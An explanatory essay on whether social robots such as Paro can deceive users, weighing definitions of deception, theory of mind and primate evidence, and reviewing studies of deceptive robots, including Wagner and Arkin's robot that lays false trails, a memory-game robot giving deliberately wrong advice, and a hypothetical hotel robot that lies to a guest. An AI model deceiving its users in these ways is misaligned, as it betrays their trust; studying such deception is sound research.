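# Can Present-Day Robots Deceive Their Users?

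## Social robots and what it means to deceive

A social robot is a physical robot built to interact with people through speech, gesture, touch or expression. Some make eye contact or tell their users that they care, while others purr, whimper or turn towards a voice. People who spend time with these robots sometimes come to believe that the robot feels something or understands them. Philosophers and roboticists have argued for more than twenty years over whether the robot has then deceived them. Much of the disagreement is about what "deceive" means, specifically whether a deceiver has to intend to cause a false belief and whether anyone has to end up with one.

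Both sides have used Paro, a fur-covered robot that looks like a baby harp seal, as a test case. Its inventor, Takanori Shibata, began work on animal-like therapy robots in 1993 and brought the eighth generation of Paro to market in Japan in 2005, according to *PARO*, a page from the Japanese space agency, JAXA. The US Food and Drug Administration certified it as a medical device in 2009. Shibata's own institute, AIST, reports in *PARO, the Neurological Therapeutic Medical Robot* that 4,000 are in use in more than 30 countries, but it doesn't date the figure.

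Paro's whiskers and body carry sensors for touch, light, sound, posture and temperature. Japan Spotlight's *Mentally Soothing Robot "Paro"* (2007) describes a control network of two 32-bit chips and eight 8-bit microcomputers, with software for learning names and actions. When someone strokes Paro, it moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes. Sorell and Draper's *Robot carers, ethics, and older people* (2014) reports that it also reacts to being hit, detects the direction and tone of a voice, adjusts to what its user seems to like, and is more or less active depending on the time of day. It cries out like a seal and does not talk.

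Sharkey and Wood explain in *The Paro seal robot* that Shibata designed Paro for older people, particularly those with dementia. JETRO's *Meet Japanese Companies with Quality* also lists autistic children, cancer patients and people with Down's syndrome as users. Paro is meant to offer some of the benefits of animal therapy without the animal. Other robots do similar work. The Associated Press' *Sony's dog robot can't do chores but offers companionship* (2026) shows a doctor and a nurse playing with Aibo, Sony's robot dog, at a medical school in Kawasaki, and notes that people at Sony avoid words like "product" and "reboot" when they talk about it.

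When introducing Paro, some care staff explain that it is a robot and others say only "this is Paro", according to Quartz's *Robots will probably help care for you when you're old*. Tampere University's *Emotional wellbeing sealed with deception* recounts an exchange from a talk by Shibata in which a therapist offered Paro to a restless patient as someone who "wanted to see you". The patient petted it, relaxed, and asked whether Paro had really wanted to see them, and the therapist said yes.

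Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, would say that Paro has deceived a patient like this one if the patient came away believing that the robot has feelings. They accept that the manufacturers never meant anybody to take Paro for a real seal, and wanted only a therapeutic object that would remind people of a pet and relieve some stress. But Paro's appearance and behaviour give some people the illusion that it is sentient or can think, and they count that illusion as deception whether or not anyone intended it.

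Sorell and Draper (2017), in *Second thoughts about privacy, safety and deception*, take the opposite view of Paro. According to Sharkey and Sharkey, they hold that deception requires "the intentional creation of false beliefs", and that Paro can comfort people without anyone creating the false belief that it is a real seal. In an earlier paper, Sorell and Draper describe an effect called presence that could explain this comfort. A thing has presence if a person who is with it no longer feels alone. A child in bed with a familiar cuddly toy will probably feel this, even if years of handling have reduced the toy to a lump of cloth. Sorell and Draper think that Paro has presence too, and the effect does not seem to depend on a mistake about what the toy or the robot is.

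The two pairs of authors discuss slightly different false beliefs. Sorell and Draper ask whether users take Paro for a living seal, while Sharkey and Sharkey ask whether users believe it has feelings. Sharkey and Sharkey agree that people rarely mistake a robot for a real animal, except under limited conditions such as a very brief viewing. But a user may know that Paro is a machine and still believe that it is glad of the company. Even if both pairs considered the same belief, they would still disagree about intention, where the standard philosophical definition of deception supports Sorell and Draper's position.

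### The traditional definition

On the traditional definition, as Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets it out, to deceive is to cause someone, intentionally, to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. That packs in four requirements:

- Someone ends up with a false belief.
- The deceiver causes the belief.
- The deceiver intends to cause it.
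- The deceiver knows or believes that it is false.

The success condition is that someone ends up with a false belief, and the intention condition is that the deceiver intends this. The last item on the list also matters for robots, because it requires a deceiver to have its own beliefs about what is true.

Philosophers have amended the definition in several ways. The most common objection is that the false belief need not be new. A person is also deceived if someone keeps them from giving up a false belief they already hold, so the success condition should cover both cases. Suppose a patient already thinks that Paro is fond of her, but would stop thinking so if the robot lay still. If its movements sustain her belief, they meet the amended condition.

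Another amendment requires the deceiver to bring about the belief through evidence. Andrew does not deceive Ben by giving him an electric shock or a drug that leaves him believing in vampires, but he does if he writes a book purporting to prove that there are vampires in England and Ben reads it and is convinced. A robot's cries and glances might well supply such evidence.

Lying, unlike deceiving, requires a statement. A liar tells another person something she believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. If Sophie tells Nicole that she got no homework today, knowing that she did, and Nicole does not believe her, Sophie has lied but has not deceived Nicole about the homework. This is because "deceive", unlike "lie", is what the philosopher Gilbert Ryle called a success verb.

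A person can also deceive without saying anything. In Kant's example, someone packs a bag as though leaving on holiday, in order to catch a thief. If the thief falls for it, the packer has deceived him without lying. Paro cannot lie, because it makes no statements, but its wagging tail could in principle deceive someone, as the packed bag does. The therapist who told the patient that Paro had wanted to see her was lying if the therapist did not believe this and meant the patient to believe it.

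Misleading is the broadest of the three ideas. To mislead is to cause a false belief, on purpose or not. For example, Steffi tells Paul that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis and forms a false belief she didn't intend. Many philosophers would say that Steffi misled Paul but did not deceive him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some hold that people can deceive by accident. Sharkey and Sharkey agree, partly because of examples from the animal world.

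The traditional definition of deception applies not only to human beings but to anything that can have beliefs, possibly including chimpanzees and dogs. A robot could therefore count as a deceiver, but only if it met the definition's conditions.

### What a robot's signals can be false about

In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher finds the philosophers' definitions awkward to apply to robots, because whether a robot has intentions, beliefs and desires is one of the things it may give a false impression about. He proposes a definition specific to robots, in which deception occurs when a robot uses a signal, such as a remark or a humanlike gesture, in a way that violates the expectations people normally attach to that signal, and when this serves an ulterior end. The end may belong to the robot or to a third party, such as the company that made it.

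This standard is looser than the traditional one on both disputed points. The robot itself need not intend anything, as long as someone has a purpose behind the signal. Danaher also does not require anyone to end up with a false belief. A robot whose user is not fooled could therefore deceive on Danaher's account but not on the traditional one.

Danaher sorts robotic deception by what the robot's signal is about. External state deception concerns the world outside the robot. His example is a medical diagnostics robot that misleads a patient about their health to tempt them into treatment they do not need. He finds this kind practically important but philosophically unremarkable, since the rules that apply to a dishonest doctor should apply here too.

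In superficial state deception, a robot signals a capacity or inner state that it lacks. For example, a robot may turn its face to you and appear to look at you although it cannot see. The charge against Paro is of this kind because its behaviour suggests pleasure or affection that it does not have.

In hidden state deception, the signal conceals a capacity or state that the robot does have. In Danaher's main example, taken from Kaminsky and colleagues, a social robot averts its eyes, as a tactful person might, while a concealed video camera keeps recording. The user relaxes because an averted gaze normally means that nobody is watching. Danaher regards this as plainly deceptive and compares it to betrayal.

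A robot can hide an ability without overstating what it can do, and vice versa. The robot with the concealed camera may have eyes that can see, so that its face doesn't overstate its abilities, and the robot with sightless eyes may be hiding nothing.

Danaher's most contentious claim is that superficial state deception is usually not deception at all. He bases this on a view he calls ethical behaviourism. Because we cannot observe other minds directly, we judge whether a partner's affection is genuine by how the partner behaves, and Danaher sees no good reason to apply a different test to a robot just because it lacks biological tissue. If a robot consistently behaves as though it cares for someone, that person is warranted in treating the care as real, at least for ethical purposes. Painted eyes are not enough to justify believing that a robot can see; one would have to check whether its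 gaze follows people around the room or whether it can describe what they are wearing. A robot that shows affection on some occasions and acts against its user's interests on others may be a false friend, but Danaher considers a robot that shows only a few signs of affection unsophisticated rather than deceptive.

Critics such as the sociologist Sherry Turkle reject the starting point. Danaher quotes her line that "simulated feeling is never feeling". On that view, whether a robot feels is a fact that its behaviour does not settle, and a robot that acts as if it feels when it does not is giving a false signal.

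Danaher's argument may be weaker against this than it first appears. He presents ethical behaviourism as a thesis about evidence and is explicitly agnostic about what mental states are. But a belief can be well supported and still false. If Paro feels nothing, then a patient who believes that it loves her has a false belief, however reasonable she was to form it, and the traditional definition concerns whether a belief is false. Ethical behaviourism may show that she was not careless in forming the belief, but it does not show that the belief is true.

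### Theory of mind and two arguments

Under the intention condition, a deceiver must intend someone to believe something false, which seems to require some idea of what that person believes now and what would change it. Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend, including beliefs that are false.

The best-known test of theory of mind is the Sally-Anne task, which Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used with children in 1985. The experimenter acts out a scene with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. Sally comes back, and the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for her marble. The right answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. A child who answers "the box" has reported where the marble is without allowing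 for Sally's false belief. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the beginning, to check that the child has followed the story. Most children pass from about age four.

The same scene illustrates the link with deception. If Anne wanted to keep the marble, she could count on Sally going to the basket, but only if she understood that Sally's belief differed from her own.

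Put together with the traditional definition, this gives an argument that robots of the present day cannot deceive anyone. It can be called the intention argument:

1. To deceive someone, one must intend that person to have a false belief.
2. Intending someone to have a false belief requires a theory of mind.
3. Present-day robots have no theory of mind.
4. Therefore, present-day robots cannot deceive.

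The success condition supports another argument, the success argument, which makes no mention of the robot's mind:

1. A robot deceives only if it fools a user, who ends up with, or keeps, a false belief because of it.
2. Present-day robots seldom fool their users.
3. Therefore, present-day robots seldom deceive.

The intention argument, if it is sound, rules out deception by present-day robots, no matter how many people come to believe that Paro loves them. The success argument has a weaker conclusion, which depends on how many users hold such beliefs and on the criteria for counting a user among them. The two arguments share no premise, so an objection to one may not affect the other. Sharkey and Sharkey reject the intention condition, but they still have to show that Paro and similar robots fool people.

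## Whether intending to deceive requires a theory of mind

The intention argument relies on the premise that nobody can intend another person to have a false belief without a theory of mind. The reasoning behind that premise goes roughly like this:

1. To intend a result, one must have it as a goal and think that one's action will bring it about.
2. The result that a deceiver intends is that another person believes something false.
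3. A deceiver must therefore represent the other person as having a belief, and represent that belief as false.
4. Representing someone's belief in this way takes a theory of mind.

Step 1 is fairly uncontroversial. According to *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021), most scholars agree that doing something intentionally requires a "pro-attitude", such as a desire to do it, and the knowledge or belief that one is doing it. Step 3 is easier to get wrong, because an agent can cause a false belief, and gain from it, while aiming only to influence what the other person does. Suppose Anne throws a blanket over the box because Sally has never looked under a blanket. Sally may end up with a false belief about the marble, even though Anne has not thought about that belief at all.

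### Orders of intentionality

Philosophers call a mental state intentional if it is about something. Beliefs and desires are intentional in this sense, even when they don't involve intending to do anything. Dennett (1983), in *Intentional Systems in Cognitive Ethology*, ranks creatures by how deeply they can nest such states. A zero-order creature has no beliefs or desires. A first-order creature has them, but only about the world. A second-order creature also has beliefs and desires about beliefs and desires. Higher orders add further layers, as when one person wants another to think that she believes something.

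Dennett's main example is vervet monkeys, which give alarm calls when they see a leopard. A zero-order vervet calls because it is alarmed, much as a frightened person yelps. A first-order vervet calls because it wants another monkey to run into the trees, and a second-order vervet calls because it wants the other monkey to believe that there is a leopard. The call sounds the same in all three cases. If there is no leopard, only the second-order vervet intends to cause a false belief, so deception as traditionally defined requires at least second-order intentions.

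*Tactical deception in primates* (Whiten and Byrne, 1988) describes cases in which an animal occasionally uses a normally honest act in a different context, where a familiar animal is likely to misread it to the first one's advantage. This flexibility distinguishes tactical deception from camouflage and mimicry, which mislead without any intention. In one case, a young male baboon had attacked a juvenile, and several adults ran at him. He stood on his hind legs and stared across the valley, as baboons do when they spot a predator or another troop. The adults stopped to look and did not attack him. The observers searched the valley with binoculars and found nothing there.

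The definition covers only what the act does and who benefits, so an animal with only first-order intentionality could meet it. Whiten and Byrne therefore treated the deceiver's psychology separately. They sent a questionnaire to 115 primatologists, assembled 75 records, and considered what each type of deception would require the animal to represent about its victim. In a record from Hans Kummer, a female hamadryas baboon spent 20 minutes shifting about two metres to a place behind a rock, where she groomed a young male, which the group's leader often did not tolerate. The leader could see her back and the top of her head from where he was resting, but not her arms or the young male. Whiten and Byrne argue that she was not simply moving until she could no longer see the leader, since her posture fitted what he could see, and they take this as apparent second-order intentionality.

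Another record, from Dian Fossey, might go one order higher. A gorilla noticed a clump of edible vine in a tree, sat down and groomed herself until the rest of her group had passed, and then climbed up to get it. If she avoided looking at the vine because the others would have followed her gaze, she was representing them as interpreting her attention. But she may only have been waiting for them to leave. Whiten and Byrne concluded that most of their records clearly showed deceit, but that in most of them it was uncertain whether the animal represented its victim's mind.

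The philosopher Jonathan Bennett was more doubtful in his reply, *Thoughts about Thoughts* (1988). He grants that a deceiver's act can influence the victim's behaviour only through her mind, but says we still have to ask whether the deceiver was relying on that. He thinks many animals have a purely physical idea of a line of sight, so staying out of someone's view need not involve thoughts about a mind any more than staying downwind of prey does. Byrne and Whiten later compiled a more extensive catalogue in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* (1992), in which the records that implied attributing mental states to others came mainly from great apes, especially chimpanzees. Researchers did not settle the matter, and *Detecting Animal Deception* (2015) lists many authors on each side.

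None of this is a counterexample to the premise. Whatever weakens the evidence that an animal represented its victim's mind also weakens the evidence that it intended the victim to form a false belief. The primatologists can call these cases deception because their definition does not require that intention.

### Three robots hide a toy

Unlike a baboon, a robot may have a program that we can read. Suppose three robots each play a hiding game with a child, using identical movements. Each robot waits until the child's back is turned, puts a toy in a box, closes the lid and looks towards a shelf across the room. In each game, the child comes to believe the box is empty and leaves it shut.

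The scripted robot plays back a fixed sequence of movements. The guarding robot's goal is for the child not to open the box, and it picks these movements because children in earlier games left the box alone after them. The persuading robot's goal is for the child to believe the box is empty. It tracks what she has seen and heard, uses this to estimate what she believes, and picks the movements it predicts will lead her to that belief. In Dennett's terms, the scripted robot looks like a zero-order system, the guarding robot a first-order one and the persuading robot a second-order one.

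Nobody could tell the robots apart by watching a single game, but Bennett's reply to Whiten and Byrne suggests how to do it over many games. He calls a fixed link between a type of situation and a type of movement a "drill". If an agent brings about the same result by physically different movements, in response to physically different clues, that is evidence against a drill. The scripted robot soon fails this test, because it still looks at the shelf when the child has left the room.

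Offering the other two robots a padlock would tell them apart. The guarding robot would use it, since a locked box stays shut, but the persuading robot would have reason not to, because a padlock suggests that there is something in the box. Or suppose the child hears the toy rattle but shows no interest in opening the lid. The guarding robot would have nothing to do, while the persuading robot would now have reason to change the child's belief that there is something in the box.

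Passing one such trial would not be enough, because a programmer could add a rule about rattles. Bennett holds that we should credit an agent with thoughts about another's mind only if no account in terms of physical behaviour explains what it does as simply. The persuading robot would have to respond appropriately whether the child heard the toy, saw it in a mirror or learned about it from her brother. These events have little in common physically, but they all affect whether she believes the box is empty.

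### What counts as intending

Whether any of the robots meets the intention condition also depends on what an intention is. On demanding accounts, an intention requires desires and beliefs in a rich psychological sense. Kneer, who is sympathetic to the idea of lying robots, concedes that artificial agents may have no intentions by this standard. The persuading robot stores a goal and makes predictions, but a defender of a demanding account can deny that a stored goal is a desire or that a prediction is a belief.

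Dennett's own account requires less. We take what he calls the intentional stance towards something when we treat it as having beliefs and desires and predict that it will do what would be rational given them. People do this with a chess computer when they assume that it wants to protect its queen. Dennett holds that if this strategy reliably predicts a thing's behaviour, then the thing has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact to discover about whether it does. On this account, the persuading robot intends the child to have a false belief if we predict its behaviour best by supposing that it wants her to have one. The guarding robot also has intentions, but they are about the box.

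One worry is that we can take the intentional stance towards anything, including the scripted robot. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, criticises the suggestion that we can adopt the stance or not as we choose. He asks why we should not always prefer a chemical explanation of behaviour, which rests on wider and deeper principles and can in theory be more precise. His insistence on economy also helps here. Anyone who has the scripted robot's script can already predict its every movement, so talk of what it wants adds nothing. But talk of the child's beliefs may summarise many of the persuading robot's movements that would otherwise need separate explanations.

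The least demanding option is to require only a goal state. Danaher sees nothing philosophically suspect in saying that a robot has one, since even the simplest algorithm has some output that it "aims" to produce through a series of steps. Bennett, in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, describes goal or purpose as the parent concept of desire, which gives some support to the idea that a goal state is a thinner version of desire. The persuading robot clearly has a goal state about the child's belief, whereas the scripted robot's output is only a series of movements. We could say that the script is there to fool the child, but then the purpose seems to belong to the person who wrote it. Danaher thinks the more important question is whose goals a robot's goals really are.

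The verdicts on whether each robot intends the child to have a false belief are as follows:

| Account of intention | Scripted robot | Guarding robot | Persuading robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demanding account | No | No | Only if its stored goal and predictions amount to real desires and beliefs |
| Intentional stance | No | No | Yes, if crediting it with a desire about the child's belief predicts its behaviour best |
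| Bare goal state | No | No | Yes |

The guarding robot fails the intention condition on every account of intention, even though its goal is just as real as the persuading robot's. A looser account does not help, because the problem is what the goal is about. This supports the premise, since only the robot that represents the child's belief ever meets the condition.

It is less clear how much of a theory of mind the premise requires. The persuading robot could intend to deceive with only an estimate of one child's belief about one box, even if it could not follow the Sally-Anne story. Psychologists usually use "theory of mind" to mean a more general ability, which a child can apply to new people and situations. If the term means that general ability, the premise is too strong, because a narrow representation of the relevant belief would be enough for the intention. If the narrow representation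 counts as a theory of mind, the premise holds, but a robot with a theory of mind is easier to build. Wagner and Arkin argue in *Acting Deceptively* (2011) that a robot needs specific knowledge of the individual it is to deceive, but that this knowledge need not be explicit.

### Deceiving without knowing the truth

Step 3 also requires the deceiver to represent the other person's belief as false. The philosopher Thomas Carson has proposed a revised definition under which the deceiver need not believe that it is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's wording, his definition is that a person deceives another by intentionally causing her to believe something that is false and that the deceiver does not believe to be true.

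The revision is meant to cover people who deceive without knowing or caring what the truth is. In one case, Michael has no opinion about whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, when in fact it is dangerous. Many would say that he has deceived her, although he did not think he was telling her anything false. In another case, Alyce puts a fake rabbit in Evelyn's garden, where a real but reclusive rabbit also lives, so that Evelyn will think she has seen a real rabbit whichever one she sees. Evelyn sees the fake one and phones to say that she is looking at a rabbit. Alyce has deceived her, even though Alyce cannot know which rabbit Evelyn is looking at. James Mahon, another philosopher who works on deception, is not convinced by the objection to the traditional definition.

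If Carson is right, a deceiver needs less of a theory of mind than the argument suggests. Michael has to intend Gertrude to believe that the bridge is safe, so he has to represent her as having beliefs. But he does not have to contrast her belief with a different one of his own, which is the part of the Sally-Anne task that young children find hard.

The revision makes a bigger difference to robots. A robot with no beliefs does not believe that what it says is true, so it trivially meets this part of Carson's definition. If such a robot tells its user "I missed you", the traditional definition rules out deception, because the robot does not know or believe that the statement is false. Carson's definition drops that requirement but keeps the intention condition, so the case depends on whether the robot intends its user to believe the statement.

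### Ulterior motives

Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, and Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, replace the intention to cause a false belief with a broader condition, having an ulterior motive. Conversation is normally governed by norms such as the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim that one should say only what one believes to be true, and by others that tell speakers to be brief, relevant or polite. In *Reasoning About Deceit*, they treat these norms as a hierarchy of goals, and a speaker normally tries to satisfy as many as possible. Deception occurs when some other goal, the ulterior motive, outranks them.

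Their example is a used-car salesman who says, "These wheels are in great condition." He may believe the wheels are poor, in which case he is lying. He may neither know nor care what condition they are in, which they call bullshitting, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. Or the wheels may be excellent, and he mentions them to draw attention away from the engine, which is known as paltering. In all three cases, he puts selling the car above being truthful. An intention to deceive is one of several possible ulterior motives.

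*Mindreading Deception in Dialog* (Isaac and Bridewell, 2014) presents a formal framework for a machine that has to detect deception. Each agent has a set of beliefs and a set of goals, and either set can contain a model of another agent's beliefs and goals. By default, the framework assigns every agent a norm of truthfulness, T, which is the goal of stating only what the agent believes. If an agent gives some goal X priority over T, the framework records this as defeat(X, T), and X is an ulterior motive.

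Isaac and Bridewell allow that X can defeat T even when the speaker says nothing untrue. For instance, a patient asks a doctor for Vicodin, an addictive painkiller, to treat a severe headache. His headache is real, but he wants to sell the drug and would have made up the headache if necessary. Isaac and Bridewell would still say he has an ulterior motive.

Isaac and Bridewell's account changes the conclusion about the guarding robot. Suppose the child asks whether the toy is in the box and each robot answers no. The guarding robot speaks deceptively if it has a norm of truthfulness but ranks keeping the box shut above it, even though it has no goal about what the child believes. The persuading robot also speaks deceptively if it ranks its own goal above the same norm. The scripted robot does not, because it has no goals to rank.

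The two authors regard a theory of mind as crucial for both producing and detecting deceptive speech, but their account of bullshit makes this hard to accept as a general rule. In their analysis, lying and pandering involve characteristic patterns of beliefs about beliefs. A panderer, for example, says what he thinks his listener wants him to believe. They find no such pattern in bullshit, where we can infer only that the speaker does not know whether the statement is true and has some goal that defeats T. A sales robot could fit this description by choosing whichever sentences had led to the most purchases, without representing any customer's beliefs.

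So their account challenges the intention argument's first premise, that a deceiver must intend to cause a false belief, but not its premise about theory of mind. Someone who holds the traditional definition can reply that an ulterior motive makes a speaker insincere, which is not enough for deception. The patient with the real headache, for example, has given the doctor no false belief about his pain. Danaher raises a different problem, that the account covers only speech. It doesn't apply to a robot that purrs or averts its eyes, so his own definition extends the same idea to gestures and appearance.

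### What people say about a lying robot

Philosophers may use "intend" more strictly than everyone else. Kneer tested whether ordinary people would attribute lies and deceptive intentions to a robot as readily as to a human. He recruited 399 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. He kept 333 after excluding those who failed an attention or comprehension check, answered too quickly or were not native English speakers.

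Each participant read a short story about Ken, who works at the reception desk of a London hotel. Some were told that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was "an advanced robot driven by artificial intelligence" that could make its own decisions. A guest asks to speak to the manager. Ken thinks the manager is in her office and does not want to be disturbed, so he says that she is not in the hotel. This is false in one version of the story but true by accident in the other, because the manager has gone out on an errand without Ken's knowledge. Participants then said whether Ken had lied, whether he had intended to deceive the guest and whether he had deceived the guest, and rated how much blame he deserved from 1 to 7.

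When the statement was false, 92% said that Ken had lied, both for the robot and for the human. When it was accidentally true, 75% said so of the human and 64% of the robot, a difference that was not statistically significant. The robot received about as much blame as the human in both cases.

The answers about intention were a little less uniform, though at least about three-quarters of participants ascribed an intention to deceive in every version of the story. Kneer's regression results imply that when the statement was false, roughly 85% ascribed this intention to the robot and 83% to the human. When it was accidentally true, the figures were about 78% for the robot and 97% for the human, a significant difference. Most people still thought the robot had meant to deceive the guest, but they were more hesitant when its statement was true.

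The wording of the story probably accounts for part of the result. Participants read that Ken "knows" the manager's habits and "thinks" that she is in her office, and the wording is the same for the robot and the human. Anyone who accepts the story accepts that this robot has beliefs, including one about what another person wants, which makes it easy to attribute an intention to it too. The study therefore shows what people infer about a robot once they have been told that it thinks, and it may not predict what they would say about a robot in front of them. Kneer calls for experiments with physical robots and other scenarios.

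There is some evidence that participants in studies like this mean what they say. Kneer cites earlier work in which he and Michael Stuart gave people the option of ascribing only "knowledge" in scare quotes to an artificial agent, and most chose ordinary knowledge instead. But people's willingness to ascribe mental states to artificial agents depends on the context. In a study by Kneer and Elzė Sigutė Mikalonytė, people were willing to call a painting by an artificial agent art, but not to say that the agent had wanted to make a painting.

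Kneer argues that it matters little in practice whether robots meet philosophers' standards, because ordinary ideas about the mind determine how people view and judge robots. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict whom people will blame. Ordinary ideas are also evidence about the concept of intention. If most people can say without sensing a contradiction that a robot intended to deceive a guest, the ordinary meaning of "intended" probably does not exclude machines, and a sceptic cannot rule them out by definition.

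Whether any robot has such an intention is a separate question. Jurors may understand what theft is and still be wrong about whether the defendant took the purse. Dennett's intentional stance does not allow a survey to settle the question, since his test is how well the stance predicts a robot's behaviour, and a survey measures only how many people adopt it. If popular judgement were enough, users who thought their robot had intentions towards them could, oddly, never be mistaken as long as enough other people agreed.

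## What present-day robots represent about their users

The third premise of the intention argument is that present-day robots have no theory of mind. Roboticists have tried for years to build robots that have one. *Beyond Theory of Mind in Robotics* (2026) traces this work to a 2002 paper by Scassellati, who borrowed models from developmental psychology for a humanoid robot. It also notes that the journal Science Robotics listed theory of mind among the grand challenges of robotics in 2018. But a robot can mislead people with much simpler mechanisms.

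### A robot that teases its customers

Turkish ice cream vendors hold out a cone on a long rod and pull it away as the customer reaches for it. *The Turkish Ice Cream Robot* (Kim, El-Helou and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot arm built to do the same with an imitation cone on a 55 cm rod.

A sensor below the customer's hand tracks its position 120 times a second. The controller uses only the positions of the hand and the robot to calculate where to move the cone during each of five tricks. In one trick, it swings the cone to the side away from the approaching hand. In another, it lets the hand get close and then carries the cone off in a wide arc. The tricks always run in the same order, each for a preset time or number of repetitions, and then the robot offers the cone again.

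The software's only prediction about the customer is where their hand will be 0.15 seconds later, which it estimates from the hand's speed to compensate for delays. The system does not represent what the customer expects or wants, so the robot would play the same tricks on someone who knew what was coming. The researchers designed its movements to match features they had picked out from videos of vendors, such as near misses and misdirection. Of the three robots in the hiding game, the scripted one is most like this robot, although this robot adjusts its movements to the hand. Paro also adjusts to its user, but the descriptions of its software do not mention estimating what anyone believes.

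Kim and colleagues recruited 91 people and lost one person's data to an equipment failure. Each participant took the cone from the robot twice, once with tricks and once without, in random order. The researchers told them the study was about robots handing things to people and did not mention deception. The tricks ran for the standard time, half that time or twice that time, depending on the group.

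Participants rated the handover with tricks as much more deceptive than the plain one. They found it more enjoyable and engaging, but they trusted the robot less and felt less safe. The length of the routine did not significantly affect these ratings, and participants who failed to get the cone felt no less safe than those who succeeded.

People will evidently call a robot deceptive even if it represents nothing about their minds, but this doesn't show whether it deceived them in the traditional sense. The ratings measure how deceptive the robot seemed, and someone who finds a feint funny has usually noticed that it was a feint.

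### Hiding from another robot

In *Acting Deceptively*, Wagner and Arkin gave a robot a model of the individual it was trying to mislead. They define deception as a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, which includes even a grasshopper's camouflage. The label "deceptive" therefore doesn't show what the robot intends, and we have to look at what it computes to find out.

In their running example, a robot at a military base has to hide from attacking soldiers. It starts with an outcome matrix, a table of what each side gains or loses from every combination of actions. Suppose there are only two corridors and the robot has decided to hide in the left one. With the values that Wagner and Arkin use, the matrix looks like this:

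| Seeker searches | Robot's outcome | Seeker's true outcome | Outcome the robot wants the seeker to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | −10 | +10 | −10 |
| Right | +10 | −10 | +10 |

The robot first tests whether the situation warrants deception. It calculates how much each side's outcome depends on what the other does (interdependence) and how far their interests coincide (correspondence). Deception is worthwhile only if interdependence is high and correspondence is low. In one analysis, Wagner and Arkin set the thresholds at 0.66 and −0.33. A prisoner's dilemma, with values of 0.8 and −0.8, passes the test. A situation in which both sides do best by trusting each other does not pass, because its correspondence is 0.2. Of 1,000 matrices they generated at random, 19.1% passed.

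Next, the robot calculates an altered set of outcomes for the seeker to believe. It finds the search that would be worst for itself, here the left corridor, and subtracts a constant from the seeker's outcome for that search. It adds a constant to the seeker's outcome for any other search. Both constants were 20 in the hide-and-seek experiments, so the left corridor goes from 10 to −10 and the right corridor from −10 to 10. These values form the last column of the table, which belongs to what Wagner and Arkin call the induced matrix. A seeker who believed them would search on the right.

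To find a signal that will have this effect, the robot predicts how each false signal available to it, such as tracks, sounds or heat, would change the seeker's expectations. It makes these predictions with a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities connecting the evidence to the hiding place. In an example with three corridors, all the evidence points to the right corridor, and the network gives a probability of about 0.93 for that corridor and 0.03 for each of the others. Finding the robot earns the seeker 10 points, so the right corridor is worth about 9.3 to the seeker and each of the others 0.3. The robot picks the signal whose predicted effect is closest to the induced matrix, lays the false trail and hides somewhere else.

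In simulation, the seeker had some combination of infrared, sound and vision sensors, or none. The hider could ask up to three questions about these sensors, and the seeker always answered truthfully. The seeker searched the wrong corridor 78% of the time when the hider asked nothing and 95% of the time when it asked all three questions, because the hider then knew not to use a false heat signal on a seeker that could not detect heat. A seeker choosing at random would have been wrong about 67% of the time.

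Wagner and Arkin also ran the game with small wheeled robots. Coloured markers stood along the routes to three hiding places, and the hider learned which markers it tended to knock over on the way to each. It could then set off towards one place, knock over the markers on that route and go to another. This worked in 15 of 20 trials, which is not much better than chance. The main problem was that the hider sometimes failed to knock over the right markers. It left the wrong pattern in seven trials, two of which still succeeded. The deception worked in all 13 trials where it left the right pattern.

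The hider seems to have part of what the Sally-Anne task requires, because it stores both the true situation and a separate, false version for the seeker to accept. But Wagner and Arkin describe the network's main variable in two ways, as the hider's location and as the corridor that the seeker will search. The difference does not matter in their game, where the seeker searches wherever the evidence points, but it would if the seeker worked out where the hider was and could not get into that corridor. A hider that represented only where the seeker would search would be a guarding robot, with a goal about the seeker's behaviour.

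On the more generous reading, the hider represented a belief in the narrow sense that intending to deceive requires, so the third premise was already false of one laboratory robot in 2011. However, its victim was another robot, which read the markers using a similar table of probabilities. The researchers also supplied the outcomes and the structure of the network, so the hider could not have applied its model to a person or any other subject.

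### Bad advice in a memory game

In *ERROR*, Rossi, Esposito and colleagues in Naples (2023) had 37 people play a memory game with a deceptive robot. Players turned over cards to find matching pairs while the robot suggested which card to pick. The researchers describe the robot as having a theory of mind. It tracked which cards the player had turned over, how often and when, and used this to generate advice meant to reflect the player's likely beliefs and intentions.

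The robot gave honest advice to 20 participants, while a fifth of its suggestions to the other 17 were wrong. The researchers chose this proportion because people would never have come to trust a robot that was wrong all the time. The more wrong suggestions the robot made, the less willing people were to follow its advice, and those who played with the deceptive robot rated it less reliable and less capable.

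Rossi and colleagues report that not all participants recognised that the robot meant to deceive them, but do not say how many did. Those who did not may have been right. A record of which cards someone has seen is a reasonable basis for estimating what they know, and it is more than the ice cream robot has. But the robot gave wrong advice because the experiment called for it, and it gained nothing if the player believed the advice. To the player, a wrong suggestion also looks just like a mistake. *RoboLeaks*, by Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, reports in a summary of earlier research that people can see a robot's deceptive actions in a game as deliberate but its verbal deception as unintentional.

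The Naples researchers Esposito, Rossi and Rossi argue in *Deception in HRI and its Implications* that a robot "cannot technically deceive" but can be an instrument of deception, for which its developers are responsible. They reviewed 16 experiments on how people respond to deceptive robots, and included only behaviour that someone had deliberately programmed. Such experiments can show how deception affects people, but they are unlikely to reveal a robot that arrived at deception by itself.

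### Language models and false beliefs

Each of the robots described so far runs a program written for one task. Developers can now have a language model choose what a robot says or does. Such a model learns from an enormous amount of text, much of it about what people think and why they act, so it could in principle have a more general theory of mind.

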